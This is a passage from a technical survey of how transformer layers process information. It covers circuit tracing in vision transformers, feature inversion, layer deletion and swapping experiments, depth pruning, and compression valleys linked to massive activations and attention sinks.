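*From Noise to Narrative* (2025) gives a reason for caution about the layer-by-layer pattern. It trained SAEs on a ViT's responses to random noise, yet the images that most activated the resulting features still showed simple visual patterns for early layers and coherent, high-level concepts for late ones. The ViT had learned from real images, so its late layers may separate kinds of object so strongly that many directions in them look meaningful. If so, the progression would be a real property of the layers, but a recognisable set of top images would be weak evidence that the model uses that feature as a unit.

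### Connecting features into a circuit

Kim and colleagues went on to ask which early features contribute to which later ones. Their "residual replacement model" describes each layer's residual stream as a set of SAE features plus an error term, the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The importance of the connection from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ is approximately

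$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $m$ is the score of the target class relative to the average class, and $u'$ is the feature's median value across the dataset. The formula estimates how much the class score would change, by way of $d$, if $u$ dropped to its median. To build a circuit, Kim and colleagues select the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before that contribute most to those, and so on back to the first layer.

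The circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple contains green-colour features in layers 0 to 5. Features for round shapes appear at layer 6, and features for round fruit appear by layer 8. A feature specific to Granny Smiths appears at layer 9 and persists to the end. Another circuit leads from colour contrast to lines, then curves, then a more complex curve.

These look like pipelines. Kim and colleagues tested how well such circuits account for the model's behaviour on 1,500 images. Faithfulness is the share of the class score that the circuit recovers, on a scale where an empty circuit's score is 0% and the full model's is 100%. The table also gives their measure of causality, which is how much later features in the circuit weaken when earlier ones are removed.

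| Measure (%) | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of the chosen features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
| Faithfulness of random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Causality of the chosen features | 54.5 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Causality of random features | 35.6 | 33.9 | 31.1 |

Kim and colleagues computed the 94.1% figure over circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, so it doesn't apply to the apple circuit, which has only three features per layer.

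The causality scores also need careful interpretation, because the residual stream carries content forward by itself. Removing "green" at layer 4 will weaken "green" at layer 5 even if layer 5 computes nothing. In the apple circuit, the strongest connections mostly linked a feature to its nearest equivalent in the next layer, except in the steps from layer 0 to 1, 3 to 4, and 8 to 9. The Granny Smith feature appears in the last of these steps, where the error term, meaning content that the SAE did not capture, seems to have played a significant role. The circuit analysis also averages each feature over all the patches and treats attention and MLPs only indirectly, so it can't identify the component that combined colour with shape. Researchers who trace individual connections inside ViTs try to identify such components.

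An ablation gives firmer evidence that the model uses some of these features. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and the circuit for "freight car" contained a graffiti feature. Kim and colleagues removed such misleading features for seven classes. The model became better at distinguishing images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue (its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect), while its overall accuracy barely changed.

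### How long the details last

A late layer that represents objects might still contain the image's original colours and edges. Feature inversion tests this by training a second network to reconstruct the image from the model's internal vectors. In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) trained a separate module for each stage of a model to recover the previous stage's vectors. Running these modules in sequence, from the later stages to the earlier ones, reconstructs the image.

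For ViT-B/16, Rathjens and colleagues trained two inversion modules, one for the patch embedding and one for all the transformer layers together. The images reconstructed from the final layer kept their shapes, colours and much of their fine detail. The ViT correctly classified 84% of the reconstructions from the patch embedding and 60% of those from the final layer, so some useful detail is lost, either in the ViT or in the inversion. When they put vectors from intermediate layers through the same modules without further training, shape and colour remained visible throughout and changed gradually.

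Rathjens and colleagues then recoloured objects in the input. The false colours survived to the ViT's last layer, but not in the Detection Transformer (DETR), a model that locates and labels several objects at once. In reconstructions from DETR's later stages, a green stop sign turned red again. Training data and task didn't seem to explain the difference, because DETR behaved much the same after retraining as a classifier. But DETR has a convolutional network in front of its transformer layers, and the reconstructions became more faithful as Rathjens and colleagues removed parts of that network.

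The ViT's patches also kept their positions. When Rathjens and colleagues replaced 20% of the patch vectors with noise before the first transformer layer, the image reconstructed from the last layer had noise only in the same squares. This led them to try removing attention between patches, leaving only the CLS token's attention to the patches. After fine-tuning, the model still reached about 69% accuracy on ImageNet. Vilas and colleagues had found that cutting attention between patches destroyed the class information in them, but they did not retrain their model. So an ordinary ViT relies on this attention to form class information in its patches, but a ViT can learn to classify many images without it.

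Colour nearly vanishes from the neuron labels by the last layer, which appears to conflict with the inversion results. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the MLP outputs, which each layer adds to the residual stream, whereas inversion recovers whatever remains in the stream. Late layers can add information about objects while colour information from earlier layers remains. An inverse network may also pick up faint traces of colour that later layers ignore, so, like a probe, it can't show that the ViT still uses colour at that depth.

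### The same order in convolutional networks

BERT's layers tend to make grammar readable before meaning, and a ViT's layers make colours and textures readable before objects. Convolutional networks show the same progression in images, so this parallel may not be due to the transformer design. Their early layers can only combine neighbouring pixels, so they have to start with local patterns. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the neurons of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and again found colours first, then textures, then objects. The curve circuit that Kim and colleagues found in a ViT also resembles one found earlier in InceptionV1, another convolutional network.

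The architecture of a ViT doesn't impose this order. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts may need several layers of nonlinear processing. If so, most deep networks that learn to recognise objects would show a similar order, whether or not they work in distinct stages.

The size of a pattern may also distort the order, much as context length distorted the ranking of tasks in BERT. A colour or a short line fits inside one patch, while a dog usually covers many. Objects could therefore appear later than textures because the model has to combine information from across more of the image, rather than because objects are more abstract. None of these studies compares simple and complex content of the same size.

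The order also depends on the model's task. When Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three of the ViTs to classify blood cells under a microscope, the share of neurons that responded to colours and textures rose, while the share that responded to objects, animals and plants fell. Objects may dominate the late layers of the original models largely because the training images contained so many of them.

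## Deleting and swapping whole layers

Lad and colleagues went beyond probes and tested how much language models need each layer by running them with one layer missing or two neighbouring layers swapped. In most positions, this changed surprisingly few predictions. Deleting or swapping layers at the two ends of the network did the most damage, and this unevenness led them to propose their four stages.

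### The experiment

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so deleting one leaves the next layer with a vector of the right length that lacks one contribution. Let $x$ stand for the vectors of all the tokens, and let $A(x)$ and $B(x)$ be everything that two neighbouring layers add when they receive $x$. The three versions of the model then compute

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{intact:}\quad & x + A(x) + B(x + A(x)) \\
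\text{first layer deleted:}\quad & x + B(x) \\
\text{order swapped:}\quad & x + B(x) + A(x + B(x))
\end{aligned}$$

If the output of each layer hardly depends on what the other has added, the original and swapped orders both give roughly $x + A(x) + B(x)$. Swapping the layers then does little harm, but deleting layer A still removes $A(x)$. A swap therefore tests whether adjacent layers depend on each other's outputs, and a deletion tests whether the model can do without a layer.

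The 2025 revision of the paper covers 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2), with 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped layers in eight of them, four from GPT-2 and four from Pythia, without retraining them afterwards. They ran the models on a million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text.

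They compared the altered and intact models in three ways. Top-1 agreement is the share of cases in which both models rank the same token first. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the vocabulary. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. With $P(v)$ as the intact model's probability for vocabulary entry $v$, and $Q(v)$ as the altered model's, it is

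$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

A model can keep nearly all its top predictions while its probabilities change considerably. Suppose the intact model gives "Rome" 80% and "Milan" 20%, and the altered one gives them 60% and 40%. Both rank "Rome" first, so top-1 agreement is unaffected. But the KL divergence is 0.09 instead of zero, and the entropy has risen from 0.50 to 0.67.

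### Fragile ends and a robust middle

The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. This range evidently excludes the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. Scores on three standard language benchmarks followed a similar trend.

Swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle of the network did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the operations can run in either order, though they say this needs more experiments. Middle layers therefore probably don't all need the result of the layer just before them. They might still need results from layers further back, since swapping neighbours leaves the rest of the order intact.

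The robustness also depends on the task. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that studies of layer removal repeatedly find mathematics to be an exception. In one case, removing half of a network's layers had little effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but made it worse at maths. Agreement averaged over a million tokens of mixed text could hide such losses, because many of those tokens are easy to predict.

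Without its first layer, a model spread probability thinly over many tokens instead of concentrating it on a single wrong one. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer acts as an extension of the embedding, converting each token's vector into the form that all later layers use. They also say the layer's output depends only on the current token. That can't be strictly true of a layer with attention heads, but it may describe most of what the layer does.

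*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already reported that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely worsened the model's predictions. It also cites a 2016 experiment on ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections. These networks also tolerated the deletion of most single layers but not the first, whereas convolutional networks without residual connections were not robust to deletion. Much of the robustness probably comes from the residual connections and has little to do with language.

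The evidence for a fragile last layer is weaker. Swapping the last two layers ruined the predictions of some Pythia models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept theirs. Lad and colleagues do not establish the reasons for such differences.

Similarities between layers gave Lad and colleagues another reason to look for stages. They compared every pair of layers using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. They found blocks of adjacent layers that resembled one another more than they resembled layers outside the block. CKA doesn't show what the layers in a block do, so they took further measurements for each proposed stage.

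### The evidence for each stage

**Detokenization** joins neighbouring tokens into words and names. If early layers do this, their attention heads should attend more to nearby tokens. Lad and colleagues measured the attention from each token to the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. They found a strong bias towards close neighbours in early layers, which weakened steadily with depth. They also found early heads that join the pieces of long words.

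Csordás and colleagues accept the measurement but doubt how much it shows. A falling share of attention to the last five tokens could mean that later heads draw on distant context, or only that they spread their attention over more tokens. The fragility of the first layer, which Lad and colleagues list as a sign of this stage, is also poor evidence for it. They say the first layer matters because it completes the embedding, and that the model starts joining tokens just after that layer.

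In the next stage, **feature engineering**, the middle layers build the meaning of each token in its context. To detect this, Lad and colleagues used pairs of sentences that contain the same word, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". They trained a probe on each layer to tell whether the word had the same sense in both. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined.

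The logit lens gave predictions with high entropy throughout the early and middle layers. Lad and colleagues infer that the model has computed meanings by this point but not yet used them to predict the next token. The inference is reasonable, but the entropy may be high simply because the vectors are not yet in a form that the output layer can decode.

From about the midpoint, the entropy of the logit lens predictions falls steadily. Lad and colleagues call this stage **prediction ensembling** and attribute it to a particular kind of MLP unit. When a unit is active, it adds a fixed vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, scaled by the strength of its activation. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix,

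$$W_U\, w_{\text{out}},$$

gives one number for each vocabulary entry, which indicates how far the unit pushes that entry's score up or down. For some units, a handful of entries get a far larger push than the rest, a pattern that statisticians call high kurtosis. If the large pushes are mostly upward (positive skew), the unit is a prediction neuron. If they are mostly downward, it is a suppression neuron.

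In all 16 models, prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint, were most common at about 85% of the model's depth, and were rarer in the last tenth. The logit lens prediction approached the final prediction fastest in the layers where prediction neurons were becoming common. In the best Phi models, nearly 15% of the units in a layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, several times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia. Phi-1, an earlier and weaker model, had fewer prediction neurons and approached its final prediction more slowly.

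The word "ensembling" implies that these neurons work as a group. Lad and colleagues tested this on a narrow task in GPT-2 XL, training probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing" using 32 prediction and suppression neurons. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model. Probes that combined several prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model. The neurons therefore carry complementary information, but the model may not combine them in the same way as the probes. A probe trained for one yes-or-no question also has an advantage over a model that must rank the whole vocabulary.

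The last stage is **residual sharpening**, in which the final layers suppress unlikely tokens and remove features that are no longer useful. Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons there, and the MLP outputs grow larger. Lad and colleagues also applied each of five adjacent layers twice, so that a model might run layers 5-5-6-6-7-7 and so on. Repeating layers in the second half lowered the entropy of the output. Repeating layers at 80% to 90% of the depth improved scores on some benchmarks.

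The repetition experiment fits the proposed stage, but it would also fit a network whose later layers all nudge the prediction in the same direction, since applying any such layer twice would nudge it further. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, the version published at NeurIPS in 2025, renames the stage "residual calibration", and its abstract calls the four stages a "hypothesis", where the earlier abstract called them a "framework".

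Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, so a calibrating layer would sometimes have to lower that confidence. In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) tracked several models layer by layer on MMLU questions and found that confidence kept changing in the upper layers after the choice of answer had become certain. They also found a direction in the residual stream along which a small shift improved calibration without reducing accuracy. These results support the idea that, at least for multiple-choice questions, a late phase adjusts the probabilities without changing the answer.

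Lad and colleagues caution that their curves for all four stages are averages over many tokens, and that individual tokens may take different paths. A token in the middle of a long name may need much more joining than a comma does, but the average curve would look smooth whether or not tokens differed in this way.

### Gradual refinement or distinct steps

Another possible explanation for why the middle layers are robust to deletion is that each layer moves the vector slightly closer to the final prediction, and many layers do much the same job, so none is essential. Lad and colleagues discuss this idea as the "iterative inference" hypothesis and contrast it with the view that particular components have particular roles. Deleting one layer can't distinguish between the two, because a stage made of ten similar layers would still work without one of them, and so would a network without stages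 whose layers all refine the same prediction.

Csordás and colleagues looked for dependence between layers more directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model than any that Lad and colleagues used. They skipped one layer and measured how much this changed what each later layer added. If layer $l$ adds $c_l$ in the intact model and $\bar{c}_l$ after the skip, the relative change is

$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}$$

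They kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts so that even an occasional dependence would count. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected later layers. Later layers changed little when a layer in the second half was skipped, although the model's output changed about as much as it did for the first half. The late layers therefore seem to do important work largely independently of one another.

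In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only for the tokens up to a chosen point and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. The late layers evidently refined the prediction at their own position, and later tokens rarely used their results.

Other measurements changed at about the same depth. In the first half, after an initial phase, the layers tended to add vectors that pointed against the current residual stream, which suggests they were erasing information. Around the middle, they switched to strengthening what was already there. Their contributions also became much smaller relative to the stream, and the logit lens predictions started to match the final prediction.

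This is the main evidence for refinement, but it also shows a clear boundary. Csordás and colleagues describe a first half that gathers information and a second half that turns it into a prediction. Prediction ensembling and residual sharpening, two of the stages Lad and colleagues propose, both fall in the second half. Lad and colleagues' units and entropy curves may show how the refinement proceeds rather than mark two separate steps. The middle boundary is better supported than the others because the evidence for it includes interventions on the layers' effects as well as curves of what the layers contain.

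Csordás and colleagues are more sceptical about the idea that later layers build on earlier results to solve harder problems. If they did, a question with more steps should need deeper layers. To test this, the researchers computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect $e_l$ on later tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score did not rise with the number of steps in questions from MQuAKE, which require a chain of facts, or with the difficulty of problems from MATH, a set of hard mathematics questions. The test used 20 examples for each level, and most of the paper's other experiments used ten maths word problems, so they could have missed a modest effect. However, another test removed one layer's contribution from the input of another and kept everything else fixed. It found that a few pairs of layers, some of them far apart, depended strongly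 on each other. The network may therefore contain particular chains of dependent layers even if it has no fixed sequence of many steps as a whole.

In their last comparison, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors in each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from those in each layer of the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers instead of adding new kinds of computation. If so, the larger model wastes some of its depth, but the two models also go through a similar progression, as Lad and colleagues' claim that the stages are common to many models would predict. Both models come from the same family, so the match may be partly due to their similar training.

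In response to the refinement reading, Lad and colleagues argue that redundancy and stages can coexist. The residual stream allows many short paths through the network to contribute to the same output, so a model can lose one path and still get the answer right. On their account, the kind of work changes with depth, while layers within each stage do overlapping work. This is consistent with both groups' results, but it is a looser structure than "pipeline" suggests, because layers that can be swapped or removed do not strictly depend on the previous layer having finished its step.

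Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers systematically counteracted each other's contributions to the residual stream in five of seven major open-source models. If layer 11 partly cancels what layer 10 adds, deleting layer 10 may do little harm because much of its output would have disappeared anyway. A small effect from deleting a layer could therefore reflect cancellation as well as redundancy, and the size of a layer's contribution would be a poor measure of how much of it lasts.

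### Removing layers from vision transformers

Bhojanapalli and colleagues intervened on the layers of vision transformers in 2021, three years before the four-stage proposal. Lad and colleagues cite that work because it matches one of their own findings, that swapping adjacent layers harms a model less than deleting them. The match suggests that this robustness doesn't depend on language or on predicting the next token, but it doesn't show that the layers of vision transformers go through the same stages.

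In October 2026, Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, reported results for several newer models. They wanted to make models faster by removing layers (pruning), so they looked for the layers that matter least. For each one they compared the vectors going in with the vectors coming out. Its importance score was

$$S = 1 - \text{cosine similarity}(\text{input}, \text{output}),$$

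averaged over all tokens of 512 images. A layer that leaves the vectors pointing in nearly the same direction gets a score near zero and is among the first to go. Viespoli and Nanni removed whole layers, only their attention, only their MLPs, or a mixture of the last two.

The table gives their results on ImageNet without retraining. Most of the models differ in size and training as well as architecture. Unlike an ordinary ViT, SwinV2 computes attention within small windows of the image and progressively merges patches.

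| Model | Layers | Intact accuracy (%) | What Viespoli and Nanni removed | Share of intact accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 12 | 80.3 | 1 layer | about 91 |
| ViT-Base | 12 | 80.3 | 4 layers | about 4 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 40 | 86.5 | 10 layers | 98.4 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 40 | 86.5 | attention in 10 layers | 83.7 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 40 | 86.5 | MLPs in 10 layers | 89.5 |
| SwinV2-Base | 24 | 84.7 | attention in 8 layers | 96.2 |

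Removing the single layer that changed ViT-Base's vectors least lowered its accuracy by seven percentage points, so a small change in direction can evidently still matter for classification. Removing a quarter of DINOv2's layers lowered its accuracy much less. Depth must explain part of this difference, but not all of it. DeiT-Base has the same architecture and depth as ViT-Base but a different training recipe, and its accuracy collapsed only after about twice as many removals.

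Oddly, removing both the attention and the MLP from ten DINOv2 layers did less harm than removing either one alone from ten layers. This may be partly because each method picks its own ten layers. Another possible explanation is that the attention and MLP within a layer partly offset each other, so removing one leaves the other's output unbalanced. Patrawala and colleagues found this kind of opposition between adjacent layers in language models, but nobody has shown that it explains the DINOv2 result.

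Viespoli and Nanni found that language and vision models differ in which parts can be removed with the least damage. Earlier work on language models had found that attention was the most expendable part and that removing MLPs did severe damage. In Viespoli and Nanni's experiments, attention was removed first in DINOv2 and SwinV2, but MLPs were removed first in ViT-Base and DeiT-Base. In DeiT-Base, the mixed method selected 11 of the 12 MLPs for removal before it selected any attention. Rules about what attention and MLPs contribute at a given depth in language models may therefore not hold in ViTs.

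The damage was smaller when Viespoli and Nanni trained a new linear classifier on the pruned model's output, using 12 other image datasets. DINOv2 kept a median of 98% of its accuracy after losing 40 of its 80 attention and MLP parts, and ViT-Base also did much better than before. So some of the original loss may have occurred because the old classification head no longer fitted the altered vectors. But many of the new datasets also have far fewer classes than ImageNet and may be easier.

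DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, was less robust, and its median stayed below that of the intact model however few parts Viespoli and Nanni removed. The version they used was trained to imitate a much larger model. They suggest that this left it with little spare capacity, but they tested only one model of this kind.

These experiments can't show whether a ViT has the fragile ends and robust middle that Lad and colleagues found. Viespoli and Nanni removed layers in order of their importance scores, starting with the least important, whereas Lad and colleagues intervened at each depth in turn. Some of the DINOv2 layers that Viespoli and Nanni kept may have been just as dispensable as the ones they removed.

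### Which stages carry over to images

None of the ViT studies described so far measured the signs of all four stages in one model, and it is unclear whether anyone has. Some of the stages would also be hard to define for a ViT, because they make sense only for a model that predicts tokens.

Feature engineering has the most obvious counterpart in ViTs. Neuron labels and sparse autoencoders both show a progression across layers from colours and textures to object parts and whole objects. Detokenization has only a partial counterpart, because a word has a fixed set of pieces, while the patch grid cuts through objects wherever they happen to lie. Researchers can measure whether early attention heads favour nearby patches, but the closest equivalent to detokenization would be grouping the patches that show the same object.

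How well one can test a ViT for prediction ensembling depends largely on how it was trained. In an image classifier, one can multiply each MLP unit's output vector by the classification head and look for units that promote a few classes. The racket-and-ball unit that Vilas and colleagues found would probably qualify. DINOv2 was trained without classes, and the version that Viespoli and Nanni tested has a single linear layer on top, which its developers trained on ImageNet to work with DINOv2's existing output vectors. One could still search for prediction neurons through that layer, but finding few of them would be weak evidence about how DINOv2 processes images.

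Residual sharpening is the hardest stage to transfer to vision transformers. In a language model, the final vector of every token is used to predict the next token, so discarding details of the current token in the late layers can help. In a standard ViT classifier, only the CLS vector is used for prediction, so the patch vectors can keep much of their original content through the last layer. Inversion experiments by Rathjens and colleagues suggest that they do. A search for sharpening would therefore have to focus on the CLS token, and a model trained without labels has no class probabilities to sharpen.

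The test that separated current from future tokens in Llama can't be applied directly to most ViTs either, because they process all their patches together. One could instead skip the late layers for the patches only and check whether the model still classifies the image correctly from the CLS token. Autoregressive image models would allow a closer comparison, but those that output pixel values instead of choosing from a fixed set of patches have no list of probabilities whose entropy could fall.

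## How the spread of representations changes with depth

Researchers can measure how spread out the token vectors are in any transformer, without a vocabulary, labels or a trained probe. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) reported that in some language models the token vectors collapse towards a few directions in the middle layers and spread out again before the output. They found the same pattern, called a compression valley, in one image model, and attributed it to training a model to predict the next item in a sequence. Later work points to a more specific cause, a single token whose vector becomes far longer than the rest.

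### Entropy of the token vectors

Stack the vectors of a prompt's $N$ tokens at one layer into a matrix $Z$, with one row per token. The matrix $ZZ^\top$ is then an $N \times N$ table of dot products, which show how similar each pair of tokens is. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives a share $p_i$, and the matrix-based entropy is

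$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Suppose there are four eigenvalues. If each has a share of 0.25, the entropy is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, the highest possible value. If one has a share of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives a rough count of the directions in use, which is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

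The entropy depends on squared lengths, so a vector ten times as long as its neighbours counts a hundred times as much. This weighting explains most of the dip.

### The dip in language models

Skean and colleagues computed this entropy on Wikipedia text for Pythia-410M, BERT-base and Mamba-370M. Mamba is a language model that processes text by updating a running state instead of using attention. Pythia's entropy fell sharply in the middle layers, while BERT's stayed high throughout. The paper describes Mamba's curves as flatter than Pythia's, although one of its figure captions groups the two as models with pronounced changes.

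The dip deepened as Pythia models trained, and it was deeper in larger ones. Within a layer, the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP showed only mild compression, and the dip appeared once the model had added them to the residual stream. This suggests that something already in the stream causes the dip.

Skean and colleagues then used the vectors from each layer as summaries of whole texts, on 32 tasks such as classifying, clustering and ranking. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the middle layers discard noise while keeping what matters.

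But intermediate layers had this advantage in every architecture Skean and colleagues tested, including BERT, which has no strong dip. So compression can't be the general reason middle layers make good summaries. They also found strong correlations between their measures and task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M. This is weak support, because any two quantities that change direction around the middle of the same network will tend to correlate.

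### The same measurements on images

For images, Skean and colleagues compared five models on ImageNet, training probes on every layer and computing their other measures. The models were a supervised ViT, DINOv2, a masked autoencoder (MAE), BEiT and AIM. MAE and BEiT learn to fill in hidden patches, and AIM learns to predict the next patch from the earlier ones.

In the first four models, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. So did the measures of invariance, which indicate how little the vectors change when the input changes slightly. But AIM, like Pythia, had a dip in entropy and a peak in accuracy at intermediate layers. The table compares these results with those for text.

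| | Predicts the next item | Trained in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Pythia: strong dip | BERT: entropy stays high |
| Images | AIM: dip, with best accuracy at mid-depth | ViT, BEiT, DINOv2, MAE: accuracy rises to the last layer |

If the kind of data caused the dip, BERT should resemble Pythia, and AIM should resemble the other image models. Neither does, which is fairly good evidence against that explanation and weaker evidence that the training objective causes the dip.

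One problem is that the comparison includes only one autoregressive image model, AIM, which may differ from the other image models in more than its objective. Another is that the autoregressive models also use a different kind of attention, which runs only backwards in Pythia and AIM but in both directions in BERT and the other four image models. Skean and colleagues examined two versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had retrained with attention in both directions. One had higher entropy than the original, but the other, which had gone through an extra phase of supervised training, had lower entropy. Evidently, removing the restriction on attention doesn't always raise entropy.

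The evidence in the bottom right cell of the table also differs from the rest, because Skean and colleagues describe accuracy and invariance for those four models but not entropy. Accuracy is a poor substitute for entropy, since BERT's best layers were also intermediate, even though its entropy did not dip strongly.

AIM's accuracy may also peak early because its last layers specialise in predicting patches. An MAE's accuracy could keep rising partly because its equivalent layers are in the decoder, which researchers discard before probing the model. But this can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT also learns by reconstructing patches and Skean and colleagues found no late decline in it.

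Mamba poses the most direct problem for attributing the dip to the training objective. Like Pythia, it is trained to predict the next token, so if its curves really are flatter than Pythia's, that objective alone isn't enough to produce a strong dip.

### One very long vector

A year earlier, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had reported a few very large numbers in the residual streams of many language models. In one example from LLaMA2-7B, a middle layer held about 40,000 numbers, of which at most four stood out. The largest was about 2,000, and the median was about 0.2. These "massive activations" occurred on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

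Setting these numbers to zero lowered the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their averages over other texts made almost no difference. The model therefore depends on them being there, but they carry hardly any information about the particular text.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that such a token forces the entropy down. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest eigenvalue of $ZZ^\top$ is the greatest total squared length that the tokens have along any single direction. Along the first token's own direction, this total is $M$ plus some fraction $\alpha$ of $R$, which depends on how closely the other tokens line up with it. It follows that

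$$\lambda_1 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}$$

In a hypothetical prompt of 100 tokens, the first vector is 100 times as long as each of the others. In units of the squared length of one of the other vectors, $M$ is 10,000 and $R$ is 99. Even if none of the other vectors align with the first ($\alpha = 0$), the largest share is at least 0.99 and the entropy can't exceed about 0.10. For 100 equally long vectors at right angles to one another, the entropy would be 4.6.

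Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues checked the account on models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. The entropy fell at the layer where the first token's vector suddenly grew. In Pythia-410M, the theoretical limit on the entropy almost matched the measured value throughout the middle layers. In LLaMA3 8B, they also removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. The vector then stayed at a normal length, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B build up the long vector in several steps, and the drop in entropy disappeared only when the researchers removed all of them.

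The causal evidence for the source of the dip is therefore strong, at least in these models. But "compression" is a misleading name for the dip, because in the invented prompt the other 99 tokens could point in 99 different directions and the entropy would still be close to zero. The middle layers may keep high-level context and discard redundant detail, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe, but low entropy caused by one nearly constant vector is not evidence that they do.

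### Mix, compress, refine

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect the long vector to attention sinks, where many heads in the middle layers put most of their attention on the first token. A head's attention weights have to sum to one, so it must attend to something even when there is nothing useful to copy. The vector these heads copy from the first token is close to zero, so they add very little to the stream. In the LLaMA3 8B experiment, the sinks disappeared along with the long vector, but in some other models they persisted after the entropy had recovered.

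On this basis, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide the network into three phases:

1. In up to the first 20% of the layers, attention spreads over many tokens and mixes information between them. Some models do this in their first layer only.
2. From about 20% to 85% of the depth, the first token's vector is very long, the entropy is low, and attention sinks limit further mixing. The MLPs continue to process each token.
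3. In the last 15%, the other tokens' vectors grow until the first is less than 10 times as long, down from more than 1,000 times. The entropy recovers, and many heads attend to one narrow target, such as the token itself or the one before it.

These boundaries mark changes in the length of one token's vector, so they don't necessarily coincide with changes in what the layers do. For example, the three-phase account has no boundary corresponding to the one that Csordás and colleagues found around the middle of the network.

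Using the logit lens, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed flat until 40% to 60% of the depth and then rose sharply. They chose not to count this change as a new phase because the long vector neither appears nor disappears at that depth.

Linear probes on the same questions gave a different curve, with accuracy peaking between 25% and 75% of the depth and then declining. A probe can use any information in the vectors, whereas the output layer needs that information in a form that favours the right next token. This difference probably explains much of why intermediate layers did best in Skean and colleagues' tasks even though a language model needs its last layers to produce text.

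### Next-token models without a dip

If heads use the first token as a harmless place to put their attention, a model with another way to silence a head might not develop the long vector. Sun and colleagues had already found in 2024 that language models trained with extra learned biases in the attention calculation did not develop massive activations.

*Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (Su, 2026) studied gated attention, which multiplies each number in the heads' output by a factor between 0 and 1. The model computes this factor from the current token's vector, so it can nearly switch off a head's output regardless of what the head attends to. Su trained a standard transformer and a gated one, each with about 450 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens. The gated model showed "no clear compression valley", and its average attention to the first token was 0.009, compared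 with 0.258 in the standard model. It also predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 14.64 against 14.79 (lower is better).

Su judged the dip by counting the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance in the vectors, rather than by entropy. The count averaged 839 across the layers of the standard model and 880 across those of the gated one. It can disagree with entropy because it includes many directions that each contribute very little. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) also describes a language model that avoids the dip, and it uses matrix-based entropy. A standard model's entropy fell to nearly zero in the middle layers, while a model with narrower middle layers kept a higher entropy there and in the final layers.

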